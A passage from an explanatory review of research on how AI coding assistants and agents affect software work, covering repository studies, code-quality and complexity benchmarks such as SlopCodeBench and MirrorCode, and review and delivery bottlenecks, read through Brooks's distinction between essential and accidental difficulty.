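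One method counts functions, the named pieces of code that each do one job. A commit that adds more functions than it removes counts as substantive, and any other commit counts as incremental. The other method uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort commits into five categories based on their messages. "Code development", which covers new features and faster code, counts as substantive work. "Maintenance", which covers bug fixes, clean-up and updates to outside components, counts as incremental work. The remaining categories cover documentation, tests and other tasks. On a sample of 400 messages, GPT-4o's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

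| Kind of commit | Average per package and quarter | Increase after Copilot | Increase divided by average | Increase estimated on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds functions | 2.5 | 0.80 | 32% | 20% |
| Adds no functions | 13.4 | 6.02 | 45% | 49% |
| Code development | 3.2 | 1.47 | 46% | 21% |
| Maintenance | 6.4 | 2.30 | 36% | 30% |

The study's main finding is that incremental commits increased more in number, whether commits were sorted by functions or by messages. But incremental commits were already more common, so an equal percentage rise in both kinds would have produced the same pattern. Dividing each increase by the average roughly corrects for this, though the averages cover Python and R packages over the whole period. After this correction, incremental work still grew faster when commits were sorted by functions, but code development grew faster than maintenance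 when they were sorted by messages. In the logarithmic analysis, which measures proportional changes, incremental work grew faster under both methods. Those results depend on how the analysis treats quarters with few or no commits, which are more frequent for the rarer kinds of work. The evidence that Copilot increased the amount of work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed the mix.

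Of the five message categories, those for code development and maintenance account for only about 3.8 of the 6.8 additional commits. The other 3.0, nearly half, were for documentation, tests and the like.

Yeverechyahu and colleagues also report that the gap widened after GitHub improved Copilot's model in June 2022, and in absolute numbers it did. Relative to the R packages, the increase in commits without new functions went from 5.0 to 6.7 a quarter, and the increase in commits with new functions went from 0.6 to 0.9. However, the ratio of the first increase to the second fell from about 8.4 to 7.2, while the ratio of maintenance to code development rose from 1.3 to 1.7. GitHub also opened Copilot to the general public that month, so having more users may explain part of the change. These results are therefore weak evidence that better models will keep widening the gap.

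Neither method of sorting matches Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental difficulty. Adding a function to convert dates from the time clock's format is substantive under the function count, though the work is accidental. Editing the overtime function to ignore paid holidays is incremental, though somebody had to decide on that rule first. Sorting by messages likewise puts work on speed under code development, though Moseley and Marks would call most of it accidental, and puts reorganisation of a program under maintenance, though Brooks would count much of it as design. Faster growth in incremental work is therefore consistent with AI helping with either kind of difficulty.

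### More coding and less project management

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used another substitute for random assignment in *Generative AI and Distributed Work*. GitHub gave maintainers of leading open-source projects free access to Copilot, using an internal ranking with a fixed cut-off to decide who qualified. Maintainers just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, and they could not move themselves across it because they did not know the ranking. The study followed 187,489 maintainers from July 2022 to July 2024.

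Maintainers with free access to an AI coding assistant devoted a larger share of their activity to coding and a smaller share to project management. They contributed more code and did less problem-solving with other people. The shift was greater among maintainers with lower measured ability.

If people had only done the same work faster, coding would not have become a larger share of their activity. The most likely explanation is that they replaced other tasks with coding, which volunteers are freer to do than employees. But the study counts recorded activities, not hours, so a maintainer who codes twice as fast and makes twice as many commits will seem to have moved towards coding even if the hours have not changed.

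The decline in project management is hard to interpret in Brooks's terms. Maintainers who discuss a problem report may be deciding what the program should do, or they may be explaining to a newcomer how to install it. A project also does not necessarily need less management because one person does less of it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) cites research in which projects that adopted Copilot received more code but also needed more coordination time to integrate it.

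A later version of the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, attributes the shift partly to more "exploration". The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy explains that developers spent more time on projects unfamiliar to them. This finding and that of the Copilot study of Python packages, which found relatively more work on existing code, can both hold because exploration is measured against the developer's history, not the project's. Someone who fixes a small bug in a project she has never seen before is exploring, even though the fix is routine maintenance for the project.

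### What changed with agents

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI coding tools between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many who appeared not to use AI in the adoption year may have been using it privately. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to check whether adopting any new tool would produce the same jump.

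Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. The increases were smaller at stages closer to a finished product. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new applications has also grown in some large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not grown in any of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues examined.

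Finished software should show this pattern if the claim about AI is true, and Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human bottlenecks in the later stages. But some of the work in those stages is accidental difficulty, such as reading through 17 times as much code to find a mistake in the handling of dates. Teams may also put more changes into each release instead of releasing more often, so the number of releases may understate what users receive.

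Developers use agents for more than cleaning up old code. *Agentic Much?* found traces of agent use in an estimated 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. Commits made with an agent were larger than those by people alone, and in a sample that the researchers read by hand, most added features or fixed bugs. A new feature can still be routine, such as a field for a worker's middle name. Adoption was more common in younger projects, but otherwise large and mature projects had adopted agents about as often as small ones. So people were using agents to change existing programs (brownfield work) as well as to start new ones.

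Agents also seem to suit different developers than autocomplete does. In the trial by Cui and colleagues, less experienced developers gained most from code completion. But a 2025 study of companies that use Cursor, by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, found that experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. The acceptance rate was 6% higher for each standard deviation of experience. The companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent arrived, according to a summary by Plushcap.

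RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that more experienced developers were more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code, by 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation of experience, and that people who planned first accepted more of the results. This could mean that the ability to specify a task becomes more valuable when an agent writes the code. But the difference in planning is small, and experienced developers may know which tasks an agent can manage. Accepting more code also doesn't necessarily save time.

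LeadDev reports that nearly two in three of the first messages people sent to the agent asked it to write code, while others asked it to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan. Sarkar suggests that agents may move software work away from the "syntactic activity of typing code" and towards giving instructions about meaning, which is close to Brooks's distinction between accidental and essential difficulty. The requests for plans fit that distinction less well, because a developer who asks an agent for a plan is delegating some of the design.

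Cursor and Sarkar later examined 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when two much stronger models came out. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, a post on Cursor's blog, that low-complexity requests grew by 22% and high-complexity ones by 68%. Developers first did more of the same work with the new models and took on more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Requests about architecture, the overall structure of a program, rose by 52%, while those about the appearance of user interfaces rose by 15%.

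These figures are strong evidence that developers use AI for more than simple coding, but they don't show that AI made architecture easier. Melas-Kyriazi thinks requests grew partly because AI-written code makes projects larger, which leaves more to document, understand and review. If so, AI created some of the work behind the additional architecture requests. The company also sells an AI coding tool, so it benefits if readers believe that AI made architecture easier, and its post describes no comparison group without the new models.

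### Writing in languages the developer does not know

Learning the grammar of a new programming language is a clear case of accidental difficulty. If coding assistants remove this difficulty, developers should start to produce programs in languages they have not used before. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, tested this with 5,346 GitHub developers. Claude Code normally names Claude as a co-author of each commit it helps to write, so they could date each developer's first visible use. They compared developers who began between April and September 2025 with developers who began later, using data from the later group only for months before its own first use.

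In the month of their first Claude commit, developers used 2.5 more programming languages than expected from the comparison group. Before that, they had averaged 0.9 languages a month. They also used 1.2 more languages that were new to their public work, on top of the usual 0.3. Two months later, they were still using 0.7 more languages than expected, but were adding new ones no faster than the comparison group.

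The first Claude commit often contains an additional language, so Quispe and Xu repeated the analysis without the languages in that commit. The increase in languages used fell from 2.5 to 1.6, and the increase in new languages fell from 1.2 to 0.8. When they instead left out every commit that named Claude, developers still used 1.7 more languages in the first month, so the result does not come only from counting the agent's own output.

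The jump looks larger than it is because the average of 0.9 languages counts every month without public code as zero. In months when these developers used any programming language, they used an average of 2.9. The month of the first Claude commit is never empty, so it is fairer to compare the roughly 3.4 languages used in that month with the 2.9 used in an ordinary active month. They used about 1.5 new languages in the month of the first Claude commit, compared with about one in an ordinary active month. The figure for ordinary months is still too high, because any language counts as new the first time it appears after the records begin in January 2024. Some expansion probably remains when only active months are compared, but far less than the headline numbers suggest.

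The order of cause and effect is also uncertain, as Quispe and Xu stress. Someone who has decided to write a program in Rust may install Claude Code because she does not know Rust. The new project would then explain both her use of the tool and her use of a new language. The additional languages in commits without Claude fit this explanation too, since a new project also involves some unassisted work. Even then, the tool may matter, because she might have given up the project without it.

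Developers who had worked in few programming languages started using two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had worked in many. This would be expected if the agent made unfamiliar languages easier to use, but developers who already use many languages also have fewer left to add.

Quispe and Xu do not claim that anyone learned a language. Their theory assumes that the developer still specifies the task and checks the result, and that an agent has no value to someone who can do neither. This assumption resembles the claim that essential difficulty stays with people, but the data on languages cannot confirm it. If a Python programmer ships a Rust program, the commits would list Rust whether the programmer designed every part of it or accepted the agent's design without reviewing it.

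### Whether a better model gets more work done

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control order cut off all customers' access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real programs. The order thus created an unintended test of how much model quality matters. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

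When developers had access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests they merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models in 2026, comparing the same developers' work in the weeks before and after each upgrade. The share merged fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). The number of merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4%, but the interval runs from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise.

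These are poor measures of how much a model helps. Before the upgrades, developers already merged about 95% of their pull requests within a week, so a better model could barely raise the figure. In a sample from the suspension study, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and in 90% nobody else had recorded an approval. Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, found a similar pattern in popular projects in mid-2025, where a single person usually oversaw the agent's work. A merge in these projects shows that the developer was content with the code, but it is little evidence of the code's quality or the hours spent on it.

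Hua's data rule out a large rise in the merge rate but not a large saving of time, because a model that halved the time needed for each change would leave the merge rate where it was. In METR's pilot experiment, which timed a fixed task, people were much faster with Fable 5 than with the older Opus 4.6. Hua's data also cover few of the developers' pull requests. During the suspension, only about 7% of the pull requests by the Fable 5 users mentioned Claude, and nobody can tell which tool they used for the rest.

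Hua suggests that the effect was small because the older model could already handle the tasks developers hand to agents. After the upgrades, pull request descriptions were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files and reported new features about as often, so developers did not seem to give the better model different work.

One week is probably too short to settle that. In Cursor's data, developers took four to six weeks to start giving stronger models more complex tasks. If Claude users behave the same way, Hua's comparison ended before the change could begin. The measures of difficulty are also crude, since a developer can describe a hard problem in one line.

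### Days that contain more than a day's work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to estimate how long recent work by 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to produce the same change unaided. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days on which the contributor made commits for that change.

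In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more unaided on 8.2% of their working days. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, though that figure is based on about two days out of 101, and it was 1% or less in the second half of 2025. On three-quarters of working days in the latest quarter, the estimate was still under 12 hours.

Epoch told the models to include in their estimates the time for understanding the relevant code, designing the approach, testing and debugging, but to leave out meetings and waiting. The models saw only the finished change, so the estimates also leave out the time spent deciding that it was worth making. If an engineer produced 24 hours' worth of such work in a ten-hour day, she was 2.4 times as fast. If half of the work were accidental, faster coding alone could make her at most twice as fast. Taken at face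 value, such a day would mean either that coding and debugging made up more than half of the work or that AI also helped with the design.

The numbers are too rough to support that conclusion. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day estimated at 24 hours of work could have been an ordinary working day. The engineer may also have worked out the design on earlier days without committing any code. Epoch treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because AI also changes what people build. These engineers were developing a coding agent, so their experience may be far from typical.

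### Routine tasks, or tasks that people prefer to hand over

Gains can appear on routine work either because AI speeds it up more than other work or because developers use AI for little else. For example, a programmer might have ten small repairs and one redesign to do. An agent could halve the time each task takes, but she gives it only the repairs because she can check each one in a few minutes. Her commits would show more frequent repairs and no change in redesigns, as they would if the agent were useless at design.

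There is fairly direct evidence that developers choose in this way. Hua cites a survey in which Anthropic staff said they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes would do little harm, and another study in which experienced developers gave agents simple, clearly described tasks. Yeverechyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate such choices from a real difference in how much Copilot helped. Their study is also the main repository evidence that gains concentrate on routine work, but under one reasonable measure, routine work gains less than the other kind.

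Evidence on large and active projects is also unclear. Copilot added more commits of every kind to packages with above-average activity than to less active ones, which Yeverechyahu and colleagues attribute to the model having more existing code as context. But a busy project will usually gain more commits than a quiet one from the same percentage increase. In METR's first trial, developers reported that AI did worse on large and complex projects. These findings could both be right, because commits record how much people contributed, while the trial measured how long they took.

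For Brooks's distinction, the reason people keep design work for themselves matters more than the fact that they do. They may have tried agents on it and found them poor, which would support the claim that essential difficulty stays. They may also keep it because a design takes a long time to check. Running the payroll code, for example, cannot show whether the firm owes $920. In that case, their choice would be weak evidence about the quality of the agent's designs. The growth in Cursor requests about architecture suggests that people delegate more design work as models improve.

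An outside event that changes the model but not the developers could help separate the two explanations, as long as some tasks are hard enough for the better model to make a difference. The suspension of Fable 5 was such an event, but developers would have merged either model's work on nearly all the tasks they handed over.

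## Code quality, code complexity and delivery after AI adoption

Coding assistants may create accidental difficulty as well as remove it. Suppose the payroll firm asks an agent to add a higher rate for night work. The agent copies the overtime function and changes the copy. Both functions pay the right amounts, and the job takes ten minutes. A year later the firm lowers the weekly limit from 40 hours to 38, and a programmer has to find and change the number in both functions. Programmers call this technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 term for shipping code that is not quite right, which adds work to every later change.

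The checking time in the formula, v, covers only the change a developer is making now, but technical debt also slows later changes. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites 2019 research in which developers wasted an average of 23% of their time on technical debt. If AI raised that share to 30%, the time left for other work would fall from 77% to 70%, a 9% loss, which is enough to cancel a modest gain in coding speed.

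### What complexity scores measure

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. It is one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions, so a function that only checks whether someone worked more than 40 hours scores 2. Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard code is to understand, and adds extra points for decisions nested inside other decisions. Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines. Static analysers compute these scores without running the code. They also print warnings about possible errors and security holes, though some of these warnings are false alarms.

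A code complexity score can't separate essential from accidental complexity in a single program. If an employment contract sets different rates for twelve kinds of shift, the payroll program has to distinguish them, and no tool can remove that requirement. But at a firm with one rate, an agent could write a program with the same score by adding an unnecessary branch for each of twelve departments.

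Comparing two programs with the same required behaviour, as McDaid and McDaid did with Zoea and Python, is more informative because any extra complexity in one of them was unnecessary. The comparison is only as reliable as the tests, because a branch that looks useless may handle a case that no test covers.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 GitHub projects that began using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a configuration file of instructions for Cursor's AI. It matched these projects with 1,380 others that had the same main language and a similar recent history, and compared how the two groups changed up to August 2025.

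In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, commits were up by only 14.5%, and after that neither measure showed a significant gain. The effects on the code lasted, with static analysis warnings up 30% and cognitive complexity up 42% over the whole period after adoption. Duplication did not change significantly.

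A larger program usually has more warnings and more complexity, even when it is well written. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that also accounts for each codebase's growth. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%. The 9% comes closer than the 42% to measuring unnecessary complexity, but it could still include some essential complexity, because the projects may have used Cursor to build more complicated features.

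He and colleagues also found that projects added fewer lines in the month after their complexity rose. They estimate that the 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, which is far too little to explain why the early gain in speed disappeared. They calculate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel that gain. They suspect instead that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. In months when someone edited the Cursor configuration, a sign of continued use, the gain persisted, but warnings and complexity also rose more.

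Most of these projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and some in the comparison group probably used other AI tools. The developers also used models from 2024 and 2025, so the study cannot show how today's agents affect code.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. Its 36 problems are each divided into three to eight steps, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation.

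In one of the benchmark's problems, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes assumptions about Python throughout the program has to rewrite it twice. The requirements describe only what a user would see, so the agent chooses the internal structure, and the benchmark therefore tests design as well as coding.

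Orlanski and colleagues measure the decay of this structure with two scores. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. Each function f has a mass,

mass(f) = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Take a payroll program with one function of 16 lines and complexity 12, and three functions of nine lines and complexity 4. The first has a mass of 48 and the others 12 each, so erosion is 48/84, or 57%. If a programmer splits the large function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero, although the program makes as many decisions as before. A low score therefore means that the author has divided the work up, which usually helps a reader, but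 not that the program has become simpler overall.

Across 15 models, erosion increased during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, although one shared helper function would have been enough. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last.

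Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in these projects and twice as eroded. The projects do different things from the benchmark programs, so the gap may partly reflect the problems themselves. A comparison within the benchmark is more informative because the problems stay the same. When the researchers told GPT-5.3 Codex to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 and its verbosity from 0.46 to 0.31, while it solved exactly the same share of checkpoints under the strictest rule. About a third of the original verbosity and erosion was therefore probably accidental.

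Such instructions improved the code from the start but did not generally slow its decay. They also reduced the share of checkpoints that two other models solved. Orlanski noted a similar trade-off in a post on GPT-5.4, which wrote cleaner code than its predecessors but failed more tests.

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that adds newer models. In the table, "all tests so far" means the program passed every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. "Core tests" cover only what the latest requirements state or show explicitly. The rows for the four newest models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, come from runs at the highest listed effort setting.

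| Author of the code | All tests so far | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| People (473 GitHub projects) | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

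GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than code in the average human project, but its erosion is still well above the human average, and newer models have not steadily improved on erosion. More computation helps. The same model did worse at medium effort, with erosion of 0.70 and verbosity of 0.23, though the run cost about a third as much. The instructions used in each run are not listed on the leaderboard, so better prompts may explain some of the difference between models. The scores are also averages over all checkpoints, so they can't be used to tell whether the newer models' code decays more slowly.

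### Building on an agent's code or a person's

Complexity scores matter only if they predict extra work. Two experiments measured that work directly by giving agents the same task on code by different authors.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of some functions from real projects and had an agent write replacements. They kept only versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour. An agent then attempted a further change, starting from either the first agent's version or the original human one. Agents usually did worse on the agent's version. The model GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45% to 32% of tasks completed on one benchmark. When the two starting points led to different outcomes, the human code led to the better one 64% of the time.

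Most standard complexity measures did not predict which tasks would fail. Differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted failure better. This suggests the two versions behaved differently in cases the tests missed, so Patel and colleagues may not have held behaviour entirely fixed. The models may also have seen the original human code in training, which would make that code easier for them to extend.

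Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested newer models on sequences of three real changes to 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, agents started once from the developers' code and once from their own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, and 14 points lower when they also had to keep all the earlier tests passing.

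Almost all of this came from mistakes the agents had already made. In 68% of cases, the agent's starting code was failing a test from an earlier change, and agents rarely repaired such failures. When the code passed all the earlier tests, agents solved the new task about as often as when they started from the developers' code (a difference of −1.4 points, with an interval from −4.0 to 1.1). Tangled structure therefore added little difficulty for these agents, but half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and three changes are too few for much structural decay.

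Agents also add a new kind of accidental difficulty. Developers keep instruction files that tell an agent how to run the tests or where to find things, and these files go out of date. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents followed an outdated test command almost every time and an outdated procedure in about two-thirds of runs. They still finished their tasks, so the wasted work, which a one-line edit would stop, does not show up in success rates.

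### Review and integration as the slow step

New code is useless until the team accepts it into the shared program. Developers usually work on a separate copy, called a feature branch, and then merge the result into the main branch, from which the team makes releases. Suppose the payroll firm's reviewers can check ten changes a day. Developers used to submit eight a day, but with AI they submit twelve. The queue then grows by two changes every working day, and coding even faster would only make it grow more quickly. After 20 days, 40 changes are waiting, and a new one will take four days to reach a reviewer.

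Waiting also creates work, because each merge alters the program that the waiting changes started from, and two changes to the same code may clash. The number of pairs that could clash rises from 45 with ten open changes to 780 with 40. Fixing a clash is usually accidental difficulty. Review involves both accidental and essential difficulty, because a reviewer checks whether the code does what its author intended and whether the project should have the feature at all.

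*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) provides early evidence of such delays. It uses GitHub's private records to identify which open-source projects used Copilot in 2021 and 2022, and compares each with a weighted combination of projects that did not. Copilot increased the number of code contributions by 5.9%, because more people contributed and each contributed slightly more. Merging a contribution took 8% longer, but on balance projects still merged more contributions promptly.

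More people discussed each change, and each person wrote more. Merging slowed most for contributions from occasional participants, who know less about the project's history and plans. Song and colleagues think developers had a wider range of ideas to reconcile. Some of the extra time therefore probably went on essential questions about what the project should become, which arose because AI made it easier to propose changes.

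CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code when developers submit it. In its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the median team ran 15% more of these checks on feature branches than a year earlier, but 7% fewer on the main branch. Among the busiest tenth of teams, activity rose by almost 50% on feature branches and hardly at all on the main branch. The share of main-branch runs that succeeded fell from around 85% in 2023 and 2024 to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years. A team that has to repeat every failed run needs about 141 runs to get 100 successes at the lower rate, compared with 118 at the higher one.

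CircleCI (2026) reported that the success rate had recovered to 76.7% by the second quarter, though main-branch activity was still no higher than a year earlier. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the company's newsletter, Confident Commit, analyses 22 million runs from August. Teams were repairing broken main branches sooner and running more checks each time. But most were still not delivering faster, and they had far more unfinished work, with 40% more feature-branch runs on a typical day than in the first quarter.

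CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* recommends "autonomous validation", which the company sells, as the way to close the gap, so CircleCI benefits if readers believe that checking code is the bottleneck. The company's data also have no comparison group of teams without AI, and a team that merges fewer but larger changes would seem to deliver less. Bowley's *More code, less delivery* questions CircleCI's claim that one team in 20 has solved the problem. That top group's automated checks take six seconds on average, which is too short to build and test most real programs.

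DORA, a research programme at Google, reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the main result as higher throughput, "often at the cost of stability". According to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*, this means that teams using more AI released more but also had more failed changes and unplanned rework. Harvey told TechTarget that the gain was "not a huge improvement".

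These are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, and the results are mixed. In the same survey, 59% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their code (Digital Watch, *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report*). Both findings could be true if individual changes got better while the number of changes grew faster than teams' ability to test them together.

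In May 2026, DORA published a further report on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes productivity falling for the first one to three months and then rising. He et al. found the opposite pattern for Cursor, with a large gain at first that soon faded. Companies may spend the early months training people and changing procedures, while volunteers can start a new project the same evening and drop the tool just as easily.

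Some large companies have changed their procedures to handle the increase in code changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reworked its testing, its automated maintenance and its ability to reverse bad changes after the number of merged changes rose. Handing review to AI does not necessarily reduce the workload of human reviewers. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites a company where pull requests per engineer roughly doubled and automated review overtook human review, yet the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled.

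### Whether agents can clean up after themselves

Wes McKinney, who created the Python data library pandas, says that he hardly writes code by hand any more and that accidental complexity is "no problem at all anymore". But as two of his projects approached 100,000 lines, he watched his agents "chase their own tails" in the bloated code that earlier agents had left. His agents proposed elaborate solutions where simple ones would do, and added checks against errors that hardly ever occur. He expects every change to become a struggle after another 100,000 or 200,000 lines, and calls this the "brownfield barrier".

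His second example weakens the explanation. At Posit, where he works, agents struggle much more with Positron, a program of over a million lines. But Positron is based on Microsoft's VS Code editor, most of which people wrote before coding agents existed. So size alone may cause much of the trouble, whoever wrote the code. The threshold of 100,000 lines is also one developer's impression with the models he had at the time, and he says these problems may look quaint in two years.

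McKinney also says that agents are brilliant at reorganising code and cleaning up messes, which supports a more hopeful view. Teams have always tolerated technical debt because fixing it takes days that they would rather spend on new features. If an agent can merge the two copies of the overtime function and rerun the tests in five minutes, the firm can fix the duplication whenever it likes, or leave it until the weekly limit changes. But McKinney says that a codebase written by agents will end up larger and more overwrought even with systematic cleaning. Posit's *AI Council 2026* (2026), the summary of a talk he gave later, makes the weaker claim that agents produce new accidental complexity "if not kept in check".

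SlopCodeBench offers some support for the hopeful view. Among the models instructed to avoid bad habits, only GPT-5.4 had cleaner code at the last checkpoint than at the first. But nobody told the agents to stop and clean up their code between checkpoints, as a careful team would do. A fairer test of cleaning would add this step and then compare how well agents handled the changes that followed. Borg and colleagues also found, encouragingly, that people could extend AI-assisted code as quickly as other code, but the application in their study was small.

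The evidence on review by agents is more limited. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* examined 465 pull requests written by agents. When the code was in poor condition and nobody had asked for a clean-up, the reviewing agents took more steps and read more material but did not make more comments.

That extra cost is for computing, whereas Brooks was concerned with programmers' time. An agent-written program could become steadily messier without increasing anyone's accidental work, as long as agents did all the maintenance and people never had to read the code. Willison (2026) describes a company that comes close to this. Its product, Spawn, lets people build games with AI, and a large group of agents develops it autonomously. The agents read error reports, decide which bugs are real and release changes every hour. The company spends more than $3 million a month on them,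 about 30 times its payroll.

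## Tests of AI agents with complete and incomplete specifications

If AI leaves essential difficulty to people, agents should keep improving on fully specified tasks but still fail when the specification has important gaps. Benchmarks can test both predictions. Researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark, so the results are not skewed by developers keeping the hard tasks for themselves, as GitHub records can be.

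The first prediction has held. Leading models had reached nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python problem reports, by early 2026. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of design work, reports that the best success rate was 97% by September. The makers of SWE-bench Verified had removed vague reports because they treated vagueness as a defect in the task. Of the 26 software benchmarks that AI companies used in 39 major model releases from October 2025 to October 2026, 24 supply a specification that is assumed to be correct and complete.

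### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives agents an unusually complete specification. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original on any input and see the output, and it receives the documentation and some example tests. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

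The new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages, in hundreds or thousands of tests. Agents can try their code on some of the tests while they work, but Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. For scoring, Epoch copies the finished code to a separate environment that does not contain the original program, so the code can't run it. The agent solves the task only if its program passes every test.

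One target, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week, which would make the agent roughly 6 to 49 times as fast. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one for a rarely used command that edits dates. Epoch calls this result near-perfect, but gotree still counts as unsolved under the strict rule.

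When the benchmark launched, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have managed only about 30%. No model solved any of the largest tasks, but failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows seven days per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

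The targets are open-source programs, so their original code was probably in the models' training data. An agent that has memorised gotree's code has much less to work out. Epoch therefore screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them, which suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for their success. Epoch can't rule out that it helped, but expects the measured abilities to carry over to unfamiliar programs.

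Writing and debugging 16,000 lines is a large amount of accidental work. But the agent also had to devise a structure for the whole program, because it had no source code to translate piece by piece. Brooks counted that as design, so unless the agent relied mostly on memory, *MirrorCode* is evidence that AI can do some essential work too. The tests do not measure how easily anyone could change the new program later, and agents in SlopCodeBench had trouble with such changes.

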